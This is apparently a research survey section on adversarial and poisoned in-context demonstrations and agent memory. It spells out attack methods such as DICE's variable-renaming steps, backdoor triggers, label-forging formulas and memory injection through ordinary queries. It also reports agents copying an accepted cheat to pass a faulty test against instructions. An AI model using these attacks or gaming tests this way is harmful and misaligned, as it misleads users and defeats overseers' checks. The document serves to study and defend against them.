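### Transfer to GPT-4

An attacker who doesn't know the target model has to compute hidden states on another model. He et al. made poisoned examples on Llama2-7B and tested them on seven other models, again altering the whole pool. On SST-2, the synonym version reduced the accuracy of the five open models by 38 to 59 points. These drops were 64% to 86% as large as when the attacker used the target model itself.

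The effect on GPT-4 was much smaller. The table gives its clean accuracy in percent, followed by the percentage points it lost under random labels and each version of the attack.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Loss, random labels | Loss, synonyms | Loss, characters | Loss, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| CoLA | 85.8 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Emo | 84.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
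| Poem | 72.4 | 8.6 | 15.7 | 11.5 | 15.3 |
| AG News | 90.4 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

Across the 15 attacks, the average loss was 10.3 points, compared with 4.2 points for random labels. GPT-3.5 lost 12.9 points on average. GPT-4's accuracy stayed above chance under every attack, so it could still do the task, though less well. All five demonstrations in these prompts were poisoned, and a contributor who supplied only a tenth of the pool would presumably do far less harm to GPT-4. The tests with a partly poisoned pool used only Llama2-7B.

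He and colleagues draw two conclusions that their figures don't support well. They describe GPT-4 as particularly sensitive to character changes, but those changes did the least damage on average. They also suggest that smaller models are more vulnerable to transferred examples. Among the open models, however, the smallest, Pythia-2.8B, lost the least accuracy on SST-2, and MPT-7B lost the most. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 resisted better, but they differ from the open models in much more than size.

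### Hidden states or sample queries

ICLPoison and Transferable-advICL both try to harm queries that the attacker hasn't seen, but they need different things.

| | ICLPoison | Transferable-advICL |
|---|---|---|
| Queries needed | One dummy query without a label | 15 labelled sample queries in the main test |
| Access to a model | Hidden states of an open stand-in | Output scores of the target |
| Knowledge of the prompt | None | The full demonstration set and template |
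| What the search optimises | Change in hidden states | Accuracy on the sample queries |

Averaging over sample queries favors edits that actually cause wrong answers. But Transferable-advICL tunes its edits to demonstrations that appear together, and a contributor to the pool cannot count on their examples being drawn together. An attacker could in principle combine the two approaches by testing each edited example in many random prompts and averaging over sample queries, but this would take much more computation.

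It is unclear which objective transfers better. He et al. compared ICLPoison only with clean and randomly labelled examples, not with an attack based on sample queries. On SST-2, ICLPoison left Llama2-7B with 18.5% accuracy and Transferable-advICL left LLaMA-7B with 55.3%. Comparing these published results would be misleading because the experiments used different models, different limits on editing and probably different treatment of outputs that are not labels.

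### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

Many systems retrieve the demonstrations most similar to the query instead of drawing them at random, which usually improves accuracy. As a result, an example that an attacker has altered appears mainly alongside queries that resemble it.

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 reviews, 50 of which are about one brand, and an attacker has altered 25 of those 50. If the system draws five reviews at random from the whole pool for each prompt, 1.2% of prompts would contain an altered review. If it instead retrieves five of the brand's 50 reviews for each query about the brand, with each review equally likely to be chosen, 97.5% of those prompts would contain at least one altered review. Queries about other brands would be almost unaffected. Retrieval therefore helps an attacker with a narrow target and hinders one who wants to harm the answers to every query with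 a few examples. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks.

Experiments on retrieved documents show how often planted text can reach the prompt. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), systems that retrieved ten passages picked up adversarial ones for more than 97% of questions in the HotpotQA dataset and more than 83% in NQ. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation Within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* reports that universal poisoning attacks worked on retrieval systems for medical questions, across 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, query and targeted information. But an attacker who plants a passage can write whatever will attract the retriever, and so has much more freedom than one who may change only five words of an existing demonstration.

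Yu, He and colleagues (2024) measured how much damage altered demonstrations do once the system has retrieved them. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, they ran several attacks on Llama-2-7B with eight demonstrations, comparing random selection with three retrievers: BM25, which matches words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare sentence embeddings. The table shows the success rate of advICL, the attack on a single known query, measured as the relative fall in accuracy in percent. MR contains film reviews, CR contains customer reviews, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences whose relationship the model must classify.

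| Dataset | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 33.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| MR | 22.9 | 25.1 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| CR | 22.8 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| RTE | 14.3 | 18.8 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| MNLI | 32.5 | 38.5 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| TREC | 18.7 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 31.3 |
| Average | 24.1 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 31.3 |

(The paper prints an average of 27.68% for BM25, but its six figures average 28.3%.)

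Retrieval made the attack more successful on every dataset except SST-2. Yu and colleagues infer that the model relies too heavily on demonstrations that resemble the query. But retrieval lowered the average success of one of their two label-swapping attacks by a few points, mainly because its success on TREC fell from 40.6% to about 10% or less. Retrieval also made the model more robust to attacks that edit the query.

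The differences between studies are much larger than the effect of retrieval. Wang and colleagues reported that advICL had success rates of 100% on RTE and 91% on TREC against LLaMA-7B with eight shots. Yu and colleagues found rates of 14% and 19% against the next generation of the model when demonstrations were selected at random. The newer model had much higher clean accuracy on both tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

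A related method, kNN-ICL, was far more vulnerable, with an average advICL success rate of 77.2%. It stores the model's output scores for each training example, finds the examples whose scores are closest to the query's, and blends the labels of these neighbours into the answer with a weight of 20%. Yu and colleagues think kNN-ICL is vulnerable because altered demonstrations change the query's neighbours, but this cannot be the whole explanation. On a two-label task, neighbours with a 20% weight can overturn a correct choice by the model only if the model gives the correct label a probability below 62.5%.

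Yu and colleagues also replaced half of the pool with examples from unrelated data. With random selection, accuracy on SST-2 fell by only 1.7% in relative terms. On the same model and dataset, it fell by 48% in relative terms when half of the pool came from ICLPoison's synonym version. The prompts had eight examples in one study and five in the other, but the contrast suggests that a contributor must alter examples deliberately to do much harm.

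He et al. also tested similarity-based selection, using SST-2 and Llama2-7B. Clean accuracy was 91.6%, and accuracy under the synonym attack was 17.4%, almost the same as with random selection. Since they had poisoned the whole pool, no selection method could have avoided poisoned examples. A more informative test would poison a tenth of the pool and record how often each method picked a poisoned example.

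### Demonstrations supplied by a coding tool

In DICE, the attack on programming tasks, the attacker also controls the retriever. Ge and colleagues imagine a malicious retrieval tool that alters examples only if it finds certain keywords, such as a particular variable or method name. Most of the time it provides unaltered examples, so a user who tries it out may see nothing wrong.

The alteration works as follows.

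1. Extract the local variables from each example, and rank them by how much the model's output changes when the tool removes them.
2. Ask a language model for 80 possible new names for each variable, and keep the 40 whose embeddings are closest to the original.
3. Try the new names in the prompt with the user's query, starting with the most influential variable. Stop once the answer flips. For generated text, a flip means that the average quality score has fallen by more than half.

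Ge and colleagues tested two open models, CodeLlama-7B and the 16-billion-parameter StarChat-β. In defect detection, the model decides whether a function is vulnerable, and in clone detection it decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The table shows results with five demonstrations, in percent.

| Task | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
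| Defect detection | CodeLlama | 64.32 | 25.81 | 41.23 |
| Defect detection | StarChat | 60.31 | 14.55 | 50.02 |
| Clone detection | CodeLlama | 79.05 | 29.08 | 44.90 |
| Clone detection | StarChat | 83.94 | 19.08 | 40.78 |

The reported success rates don't match the accuracies. In clone detection, StarChat's accuracy fell by 64.86 points, so at least 77% of its originally correct answers became wrong, yet the reported success rate is 40.78%. The accuracies are probably a better measure of the attack's effect. Accuracy fell further with more demonstrations, but each success also took more model calls, one to four with one demonstration and 114 to 252 with five.

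Results on generated text varied widely. When the models translated Java into C# with seven demonstrations, average scores fell by 61.72% for CodeLlama but only 8.36% for StarChat.

All of these attacks target a known query. Ge and colleagues also built a reusable version, which closely follows Transferable-advICL. They made these demonstrations on CodeLlama and tested them on code summarisation with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average scores fell by 2.6% to 24.2%, and six of the eight falls were below 10%. Because the queries and the model changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each change weakened the attack. Testing the same demonstrations on new queries with CodeLlama would have separated the two effects.

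### A backdoor that serves many queries

Like the reusable attacks, ICLAttack uses one set of poisoned demonstrations for many queries, but in its main version each query must also contain the trigger sentence. Zhao and colleagues count a success when a query from another class, with the trigger added, receives the target label.

The attack worked on models with up to 180 billion parameters. On SST-2, it succeeded 98.24% of the time against OPT-66B and 86.58% against Falcon-180B. These rates are far higher than for most reusable demonstrations, but the trigger makes the task easier because the model only has to associate one sentence with a label.

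The attack's success depended heavily on the position of the trigger sentence. On OPT-6.7B, the success rate was 99.78% with the sentence at the end of the demonstrations and the query, 36.19% with it at the beginning, and 19.80% with it in random positions. The low rate for random positions suggests that the sentence doesn't simply make any review sound negative.

ICLAttack would be hard to carry out by poisoning a shared pool. Its success rate stayed above 90% only when the prompt contained more than four poisoned examples. If a system drew 12 demonstrations at random from a pool that was 10% poisoned, only about 0.4% of prompts would contain five or more poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the attacker builds the whole demonstration set.

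## Why the same demonstrations mislead many queries: theory and internal measurements

The attacks described so far show that one altered demonstration set can mislead a model on many queries, but they don't explain why. To find out, some researchers train small transformers on numerical tasks, where they can write the model's prediction as a formula and calculate exactly how an altered demonstration changes it. These models are far simpler than the ones people use. Other researchers record or change the hidden states of language models.

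### A transformer that takes one gradient step

Anwar and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and "linear" attention, which lacks the softmax step that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into weights. It learns the regression task described earlier, in which y = w · x and the model has to work out w from the demonstrations. After training, its prediction for a query is

ŷ(x_query) = (1/M) Σ y_i x_iᵀ W x_query

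where M is the number of demonstrations and W is a matrix that the model learned in training. Earlier research had shown that this amounts to one step of gradient descent on the demonstrations. The connection is easiest to see with W left out. Start from w = 0 and measure the average squared error on the demonstrations, (1/2M) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)². Its gradient at w = 0 is −(1/M) Σ y_i x_i, so one step of size 1 in the opposite direction gives

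w = (1/M) Σ y_i x_i

and the prediction is x_query · w.

This rule simply adds up the demonstrations, with no check for outliers. Anwar and colleagues prove that an attacker who replaces any single pair can therefore force any output, y_bad. The attacker can draw the new vector x_adv at random, like the others, and calculate the label that goes with it. With W left out, that label is

y_adv = ( M · y_bad − Σ y_i x_i · x_query ) / ( x_adv · x_query )

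where the sum runs over the demonstrations that the attacker leaves alone. Alternatively, the attacker can pick any label other than zero and calculate the vector. Both versions work with probability 1 and at every point in training, so training for longer does not remove the weakness.

The query appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the attacker must know it before forging the pair. The theorem therefore covers the setting of advICL, which attacks one known query, and does not by itself explain transfer to other queries. But the prediction rule also determines how the forged pair affects every other query.

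### What one forged label does to other queries

The following example is invented for illustration and uses the simplified rule without W. The true weights are (1, 2), and there are four demonstrations:

- (1, 1) with label 3
- (1, −1) with label −1
- (−1, 1) with label 1
- (−1, −1) with label −3

The rule gives w = (1, 2), so the model has learned the task perfectly. Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer −5 to the query (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1. Changing the first label from 3 to −21 makes w = (−5, −4), which gives that answer. The table shows the effect on this query and three others. The last column shows a different attack, which changes the first two labels to −9 and 3 and makes w = (−1, −2).

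| Query | Clean demonstrations | One label changed | Two labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −5 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 5 | 1 |

The single change also spoils the answer to (0, 1), which the attacker never considered. It leaves (1, −1) alone and pushes (−1, 0) up instead of down. In general, adding Δ to the label of demonstration j moves the prediction for any query q by

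(Δ / M) · (x_j · q)

The damage to a query therefore depends on how closely it aligns with the altered demonstration. The vector (1, −1) is at right angles to (1, 1), so it is unaffected. This may also help explain why Yu and colleagues found advICL more successful on most datasets when the system retrieved demonstrations that resembled the query.

The effect on unseen queries depends heavily on whether the attacker forges the label or the vector. If the attacker calculates the vector, it points along the attacked query or directly away from it, so it mainly affects queries similar to that one. With 20 random coordinates, as in Anwar and colleagues' experiments, two queries are usually nearly perpendicular, and the forged pair shifts the prediction for a new query only about 22% as much as for the attacked one. If the attacker keeps a random vector and calculates the label, the shift for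 a new query is equally likely to be larger or smaller than for the attacked one. In both cases, the prediction for a new query is equally likely to move up or down, so the attacker does damage without controlling the result.

Partial damage matters more when the answers are labels. Suppose the model answers "Positive" when its prediction is above zero and "Negative" otherwise. In the example, changing one label would then reverse the answer for 86% of query directions. With 20 coordinates, however, a very large label would typically leave about half of the answers right, because it makes w point almost entirely along one demonstration, which is usually nearly perpendicular to the true weights. The model would then do no better than guessing, much as it did under Transferable-advICL on film reviews.

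### Rewriting the whole task

Changing two labels in the example reverses every answer, even for queries the attacker didn't anticipate, because it replaces the task the model has learned, w = (1, 2), with its opposite.

The same reasoning suggests that sample queries help an attacker by narrowing the possible weights. Requiring the answer −1 for (1, 0) and −2 for (0, 1) leaves only the weights (−1, −2), which determine the answer to every other query. In this model, two independent sample queries are enough for two coordinates, and 20 are enough for 20. With fewer, some directions remain unconstrained, and the attack may fail on queries in those directions. Wang and colleagues' finding that more sample queries improved transfer is consistent with this model, although nobody knows how many coordinates a task like sentiment classification has inside a language model.

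An attacker who can choose both the vector and the label of a single demonstration can change the whole task. Replacing the first demonstration with the vector (−5, −13) and the label 1 also gives w = (−1, −2). The attacker needs to know the other three demonstrations but none of the queries. However, the new pair would stand out, because all the other coordinates are 1 or −1. Attacks on text must work within limits that rule out such extreme edits.

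The simplified rule has no constant term, so it leaves out what may be the easiest way to mislead every query, which is to shift all predictions by the same amount. Its predictions for x and −x are always opposites, so no attack can raise both, but GGI seems to raise both when it forces the answer "Positive". Adding a third coordinate, fixed at 1, to every input supplies the missing term. If the attacker then raises all four labels in the example by 10, the changes cancel out in the first two coordinates, and every prediction rises by 10. A uniform shift like this may let GGI work with so few sample queries.

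### Attacks on trained transformers

No such formula exists for ordinary transformers, so Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks on them. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on the same task, with 40 demonstrations per prompt. The main model had eight layers and 6.4 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. To attack a model, they picked a few demonstrations at random, set the part they would alter to zero, and took 100 gradient steps towards the target answer. They limited the number of altered demonstrations but not the size of the changes.

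On average over 1,000 prompts and three separately trained models, altering the vector in one demonstration brought the prediction very close to the target. Doing the same by altering labels usually required changing several demonstrations, whereas one label is enough in the linear model.

The search may account for part of that difference. Anwar and colleagues also attacked ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model. Each of its predictions is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing any one label with a nonzero weight can produce any output. Yet even with 1,000 gradient steps, attacks on a single label were much less successful than attacks on a single vector. A single-label attack on a transformer may therefore exist even when the search fails to find one.

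Longer prompts made the transformers more robust when the attacker altered a fixed number of demonstrations. When the attacker altered a fixed proportion, prompt length made almost no difference. This suggests that the attacks on language models grew stronger with more shots because more demonstrations were altered, not because the prompts were longer. The comparison is imperfect, since Anwar and colleagues trained a separate model for each length.

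### Control over the answer transfers poorly

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether attacks transferred between models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random initial weights. They altered the vectors of three demonstrations to force a target answer on one model and gave the same prompt to the others. The attacks transferred well among models with three or six layers, but transfer worsened steadily as the models got larger. Attacks between models of different depths showed a similar pattern. Altering seven labels instead of three vectors gave the same trend.

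The larger models solved ordinary prompts about equally well, so the result suggests that they learned different ways of solving them. Anwar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models use different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

These tests measure only whether the second model gives the attacker's target answer. Causing any wrong answer is a much easier goal. As described earlier, attacks calculated for the linear transformer caused large errors in GPT-2-style models but did not produce the target answer. This difference may explain why BAM-ICL and ICLPoison, which in practice only try to cause errors, transferred to other language models. Those models' training text also overlapped, which could make their weaknesses more alike.

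Some researchers had argued that transformers trained on regression in effect carry out least squares. If so, the two should make the same mistakes on the same altered prompts. When Anwar and colleagues altered vectors to attack least squares, some transformers made predictions similar to those of least squares. When they attacked the transformers instead, the predictions of the two methods differed far more. The transformers thus seem to share some of the weaknesses of least squares and to have others that a linear formula would not capture.

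### Misleading a model with correct examples

Examples can mislead a model even when they are all true. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, known as context hijacking. The researchers asked GPT-2 models from 2019 to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and all of the models correctly answered "tennis". They then put a true sentence before the prompt, saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, and repeated it until the answer changed to "basketball". This took two repeats on the 12-layer model, eight on the 24-layer model and eleven on the 36-layer model. Deeper models also needed more repeats on average across four types of task.

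Li and colleagues analyse linear transformers that sort vectors into two classes. The correct label is the sign of w* · x, where w* varies from prompt to prompt around a fixed average. The model learns that average in training, which lets it answer reasonably well without any demonstrations. They build the misleading context by moving the query onto the boundary between the two classes, giving it the opposite label, and repeating this pair N times. The example counts as correct because a point just across the boundary would have that label.

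In this analysis, a transformer with L layers takes L gradient steps, starting from the memorised average. The best step size shrinks in proportion to 1/(nL), where n is the number of demonstrations in the training prompts. The error under attack then satisfies

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ · ( 1 − Θ̃( N·d / (n·L) ) )^L

Here d is the number of coordinates, c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and Θ̃ means "proportional to, apart from logarithmic factors". The error bound rises with more misleading examples and falls with longer training prompts or more layers. If N is small enough compared with n, the misleading examples have almost no effect. In simulations, accuracy fell towards 50% as N grew, but it fell more slowly in models trained on longer prompts. Deeper models also stayed more accurate.

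The formula explains the direction of the depth effect better than its size. If the hidden factor is 1 and N·d/n is 0.5, the term in brackets, raised to the power L, is 0.50 for one layer, 0.59 for four, 0.600 for 12 and 0.604 for 36. Almost all the benefit comes from the first few layers, so the formula can't account for an increase from two repeats at 12 layers to eleven at 36 unless the hidden factor also changes a lot. The larger GPT-2 models also have many more parameters, and may simply have learned the facts about Nadal more firmly.

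Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but their attack searches for changes tailored to each model, without limiting their size, while Li and colleagues give every model the same kind of example. Depth may help against a fixed context without helping against an attacker who adapts to the model. The two studies also used different types of attention.

Like the single-pair theorem, context hijacking starts from a known query. Every gradient step uses the same repeated vector, so the weights move only along that vector. Other queries are affected in proportion to their alignment with it, as in the example with one changed label. Li and colleagues did not test the misleading contexts on other queries.

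### Task vectors in language models

GPT-style language models process text from left to right, so each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Because the demonstrations come before the query, their hidden states are the same for every query, and an edit to them gives every query the same altered states. The architecture alone doesn't determine how much an edit will affect a given query, because different queries may draw on different parts of the demonstrations.

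Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found evidence that what queries draw on is often very compact. They propose that the model compresses the demonstrations S into a single vector θ(S) and then applies it to the query x:

answer = f(x; θ(S))

The tests covered 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, on models that included LLaMA and Pythia. Every example had the form "France → Paris".

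1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query.
2. Copy the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a new query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and replace the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the copied vector.

The models kept about 80–90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10–20% when they received neither the demonstrations nor the vector. In a further test, the researchers put demonstrations of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. With demonstrations of turning verbs into the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, LLaMA-7B gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This is causal evidence because changing the vector changed the answers.

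If the same mechanism handles adversarial demonstrations, it would explain why they can mislead many queries, because an edit that shifts θ changes the function the model applies to every query. Such an edit would be the language-model counterpart of changing w from (1, 2) to (−1, −2).

But Hendel and colleagues used only clean demonstrations. They also found that a task's vectors stay close together when the demonstrations change, so a successful attack would have to move the vector further than an ordinary change of examples does. ICLPoison comes closest to a test. It edits demonstrations to distort the last token's hidden states, and these edits lower accuracy on unseen queries. But it distorts every layer, so the harm may not come from the task vector. A direct test would insert a vector from adversarial demonstrations into prompts without demonstrations and check whether accuracy falls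 as far as it does with the full adversarial prompt.

### What the task vector leaves out

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that the task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and works like a single demonstration. If so, editing demonstration i moves the vector by that demonstration's weight, β_i, times the change in its representation, whatever the query. Dong and colleagues prove that such vectors can arise in linear transformers. In a language model, they altered one demonstration at a time and measured how far the vector moved. Altering later demonstrations generally moved it more, so if adversarial edits do their harm by moving the vector, edits near the end of the prompt should do the most harm.

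The conjecture also predicts that a single task vector will fail on a task that runs in both directions, such as changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case, because one demonstration can convey only a simple mapping. With ten demonstrations, Llama-7B did this task perfectly, but with only the task vector its accuracy was 55%, close to guessing between the two cases. The vector worked well for each direction separately, with accuracies of 91% and 99%. On converting verbs between the present tense and the "-ing" form in both directions, accuracy was 80% with demonstrations and 41% with the vector.

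The full prompt evidently gives the model information that a single vector does not hold. An attack could therefore damage the vector but leave the model with enough information to answer correctly, or it could cause errors without damaging the vector.

Experiments on small models also suggest that transformers do not always form a compact summary. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers from scratch on regression and other synthetic tasks. On linear regression, a three-layer model using only the task vector had an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions, but it did better with the full demonstrations. In most settings the vectors were noisy, and they became less distinct in deeper models, where information about the task seemed to spread across layers. The attacks of Anwar and colleagues transferred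 worst between their larger models, perhaps because each model spread the information in its own way, but nobody has tested this explanation.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) challenges the idea of a single vector more directly. It separates whether researchers can read the task from a hidden state from whether changing that state changes the model's behaviour. Interventions at a single position failed to change the task, and the paper instead attributes in-context learning to output templates distributed across the prompt. An attack could still transfer across queries, because any templates stored in the demonstrations are also the same for every query. But the attacker might need to disturb several places at once, and inspecting one hidden state would be a poor way to detect the attack.

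### Attention to altered words

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the words GGI adds work by drawing the model's attention away from the query. Their evidence is an attention map for one attacked film-review prompt on LLaMA-7B, which shows how much weight the model gives each earlier token when it produces its answer. Two of the added words received the largest weights.

This is a correlation in a single example. Attention weights show where the model takes information from, but not how that information affects the answer. The added words might attract attention because they are odd, while something else causes the wrong answer. Comparing the attention map with one for random added words would help, as would blocking attention to the added words and checking whether the correct answer returns.

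*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) examined attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. It compared how much attention each head gave a demonstration with how much corrupting that demonstration changed the head's output. The two were only weakly correlated, so heavy attention to an altered word is not a reliable sign that the word causes the harm.

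Disabling attention heads provides stronger evidence. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) identifies "false induction heads" in the later layers of language models. These heads attend to the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query and make the model more likely to repeat those labels, even when they are false. Disabling them closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect demonstrations, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the demonstrations were correct. The heads therefore cause a substantial part of the drop in accuracy, though over half of the gap remained.

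The demonstrations in that study had false labels, whereas most of the attacks covered here keep the labels and alter the inputs. The finding applies most directly when the edits reverse the meaning of a review, as in some published BAM-ICL examples. It applies less directly to GGI, which adds words but leaves the original review and its label intact.

A model can also follow false demonstrations by inferring a rule from them instead of copying a label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines sums whose answers are all one too high. Copying an earlier answer would not work for a new sum, so the model has to infer the rule "add one" and apply it. Using path patching, which replaces the signals passing between chosen parts of the model to see how the output changes, the researchers found two further groups of heads that help to process false demonstrations. A false rule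 can affect every query to which the model applies it, whereas a copied label mainly affects queries that resemble the altered demonstration. This contrast resembles the one in the linear example.

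## Evidence from newer models and from agents that store examples

A model that infers a false rule from a few demonstrations might apply it well outside the task they came from. Afonin and colleagues tested this in recent models by filling the prompt with examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area and then asking harmless questions about something else. With 16 examples, 1% to 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the area, and the effect appeared with as few as two examples. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and had previously produced it by fine-tuning a model's weights or steering its hidden states.

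Larger models were usually more susceptible, and reasoning explicitly before answering did not reliably protect them. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. Telling models to put safety first lowered the rate and telling them to put the context first raised it, which is consistent with this explanation.

Nobody optimised these examples, and a reader could see the bad behaviour in their answers. The result therefore shows that an obvious bad pattern can spread to unrelated queries in recent models, but not that slight edits to correct demonstrations can have the same effect.

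### The same text as demonstrations and as documents

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad text in the prompt has this effect even when it isn't presented as demonstrations. They presented each set of eight bad answers in two ways: as the assistant's earlier replies to a user's questions, and as excerpts from documents for the model to consult. They drew ten separate sets about risky investments and ten about extreme sports, and tried each set on 64 questions.

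On Gemini 3.1 Pro, misaligned answers were 30.0 percentage points more common with the investment demonstrations than with the same text as documents, and 31.6 points more common with the sports demonstrations. The documents produced almost no misaligned answers. All 20 sets showed a gap, so the effect did not depend on which examples were chosen. The gap also appeared on a subset of 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime, where the rates were 28.6% and 31.4% with demonstrations, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% with documents.

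The rate of misaligned responses depended on whether the prompt implied that the model should continue the behaviour. Gemini gave misaligned responses 3.9% of the time when shown a log of the bad financial answers, but 52.3% when also told to continue in the same style. The same instruction raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%. It had no effect with safe documents of matching length, so the instruction alone was not the cause. Demonstrations seem to work without the instruction because their format already implies it.

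Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Afonin and colleagues did find the effect in the Qwen family, perhaps because they used different versions, examples or prompts. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. On Gemini, the gap for financial advice was largest with two to eight examples and shrank with more, because the model refused more often. By contrast, the attacks on older classifiers usually grew stronger with more examples.

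### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

When AI agents share a record of their work, each entry can serve as a demonstration for the next agent, even if nobody wrote it as one. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Before submitting, agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' code, where each entry was usually labelled accepted or rejected.

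The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, though 16,129 of the agents came from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated in another experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

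| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

When Luna saw no cheat, its cheating rate ranged from 0% to 44% across experiments, so comparisons within an experiment are safer than any single rate. One sentence in the instructions made a large difference. When lone agents read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Agents evidently took the record as permission to cheat as well as a method. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code was the same.

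To test whether the habit carried over, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When it came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the first problem was still in the conversation, so the cheat could still act as a demonstration. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The carry-over therefore seems to depend mostly on the example staying in the context. Both experiments used only Luna.

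Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

As in the attacks described so far, one example changed behaviour on a problem it was not made for. But this was not an attack in the same sense. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but no search optimised it to mislead other agents, and the automatic check really did accept such code. The agents also broke a rule they had been given, rather than misclassifying a query as an attacked classifier does. An attacker with access to such a record might not need to optimise anything, at least against the more susceptible models.

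### How memory supplies demonstrations

Many agents keep a long-term memory of past cases. For a new query q, the agent finds the k stored queries most similar to it and places them in the prompt with the reasoning that went with them:

(q₁, R₁), ..., (q_k, R_k), q

Here R_i is the reasoning recorded for the past query q_i. The system assembles this few-shot prompt itself, much like the classifiers described earlier that retrieve their demonstrations. If several users share one memory, a record from one user's session can become a demonstration in another's.

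*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) divides attacks on memory into two stages. The agent must first retrieve the poisoned record, and the record must then mislead it through in-context learning. The chance of success on a later query is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieval) × P(the agent follows the record, given retrieval)

A high success rate at one stage of an attack does not guarantee a high success rate overall. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested an early attack, *AgentPoison*, on agents for driving, question answering and health records, built on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3 models. They assumed that the attacker could write a few records directly into memory and get a trigger phrase into later queries. On average, all the retrieved records were poisoned for 81.2% of new queries that contained the trigger, but the attack had its intended final effect for only 62.6% of them. The paper's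 headline success rate of over 80% matches the retrieval figure.

Even the lower figure may overstate the attack's effect. When the health-records agent used LLaMA3, the poisoned records led to the target action in only 7.7% or 21.5% of cases, depending on the retriever, yet the attack counted as successful on 66% to 69% of queries. Some of those successes must have had another cause. The agent answered only about a third of the queries correctly even without an attack.

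### Poisoning memory as an ordinary user

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both assumptions. Their attack, MINJA, requires only a user account on an agent whose memory is shared. The attacker picks a term, such as a patient's ID number, and sends queries that lead the agent itself to write misleading records about it. Later, when another user asks about that patient, the agent retrieves these records and looks up a different patient.

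Dong and colleagues tested the poisoned memory on separate queries that contained the chosen term. The attack succeeded on 76.8% of them on average, ranging from 57.0% for patient IDs in a hospital database to 98.9% for a GPT-4o shopping agent. The attack therefore transferred across queries, but only those about one subject. Queries on other subjects were largely unaffected, though accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by ten points.

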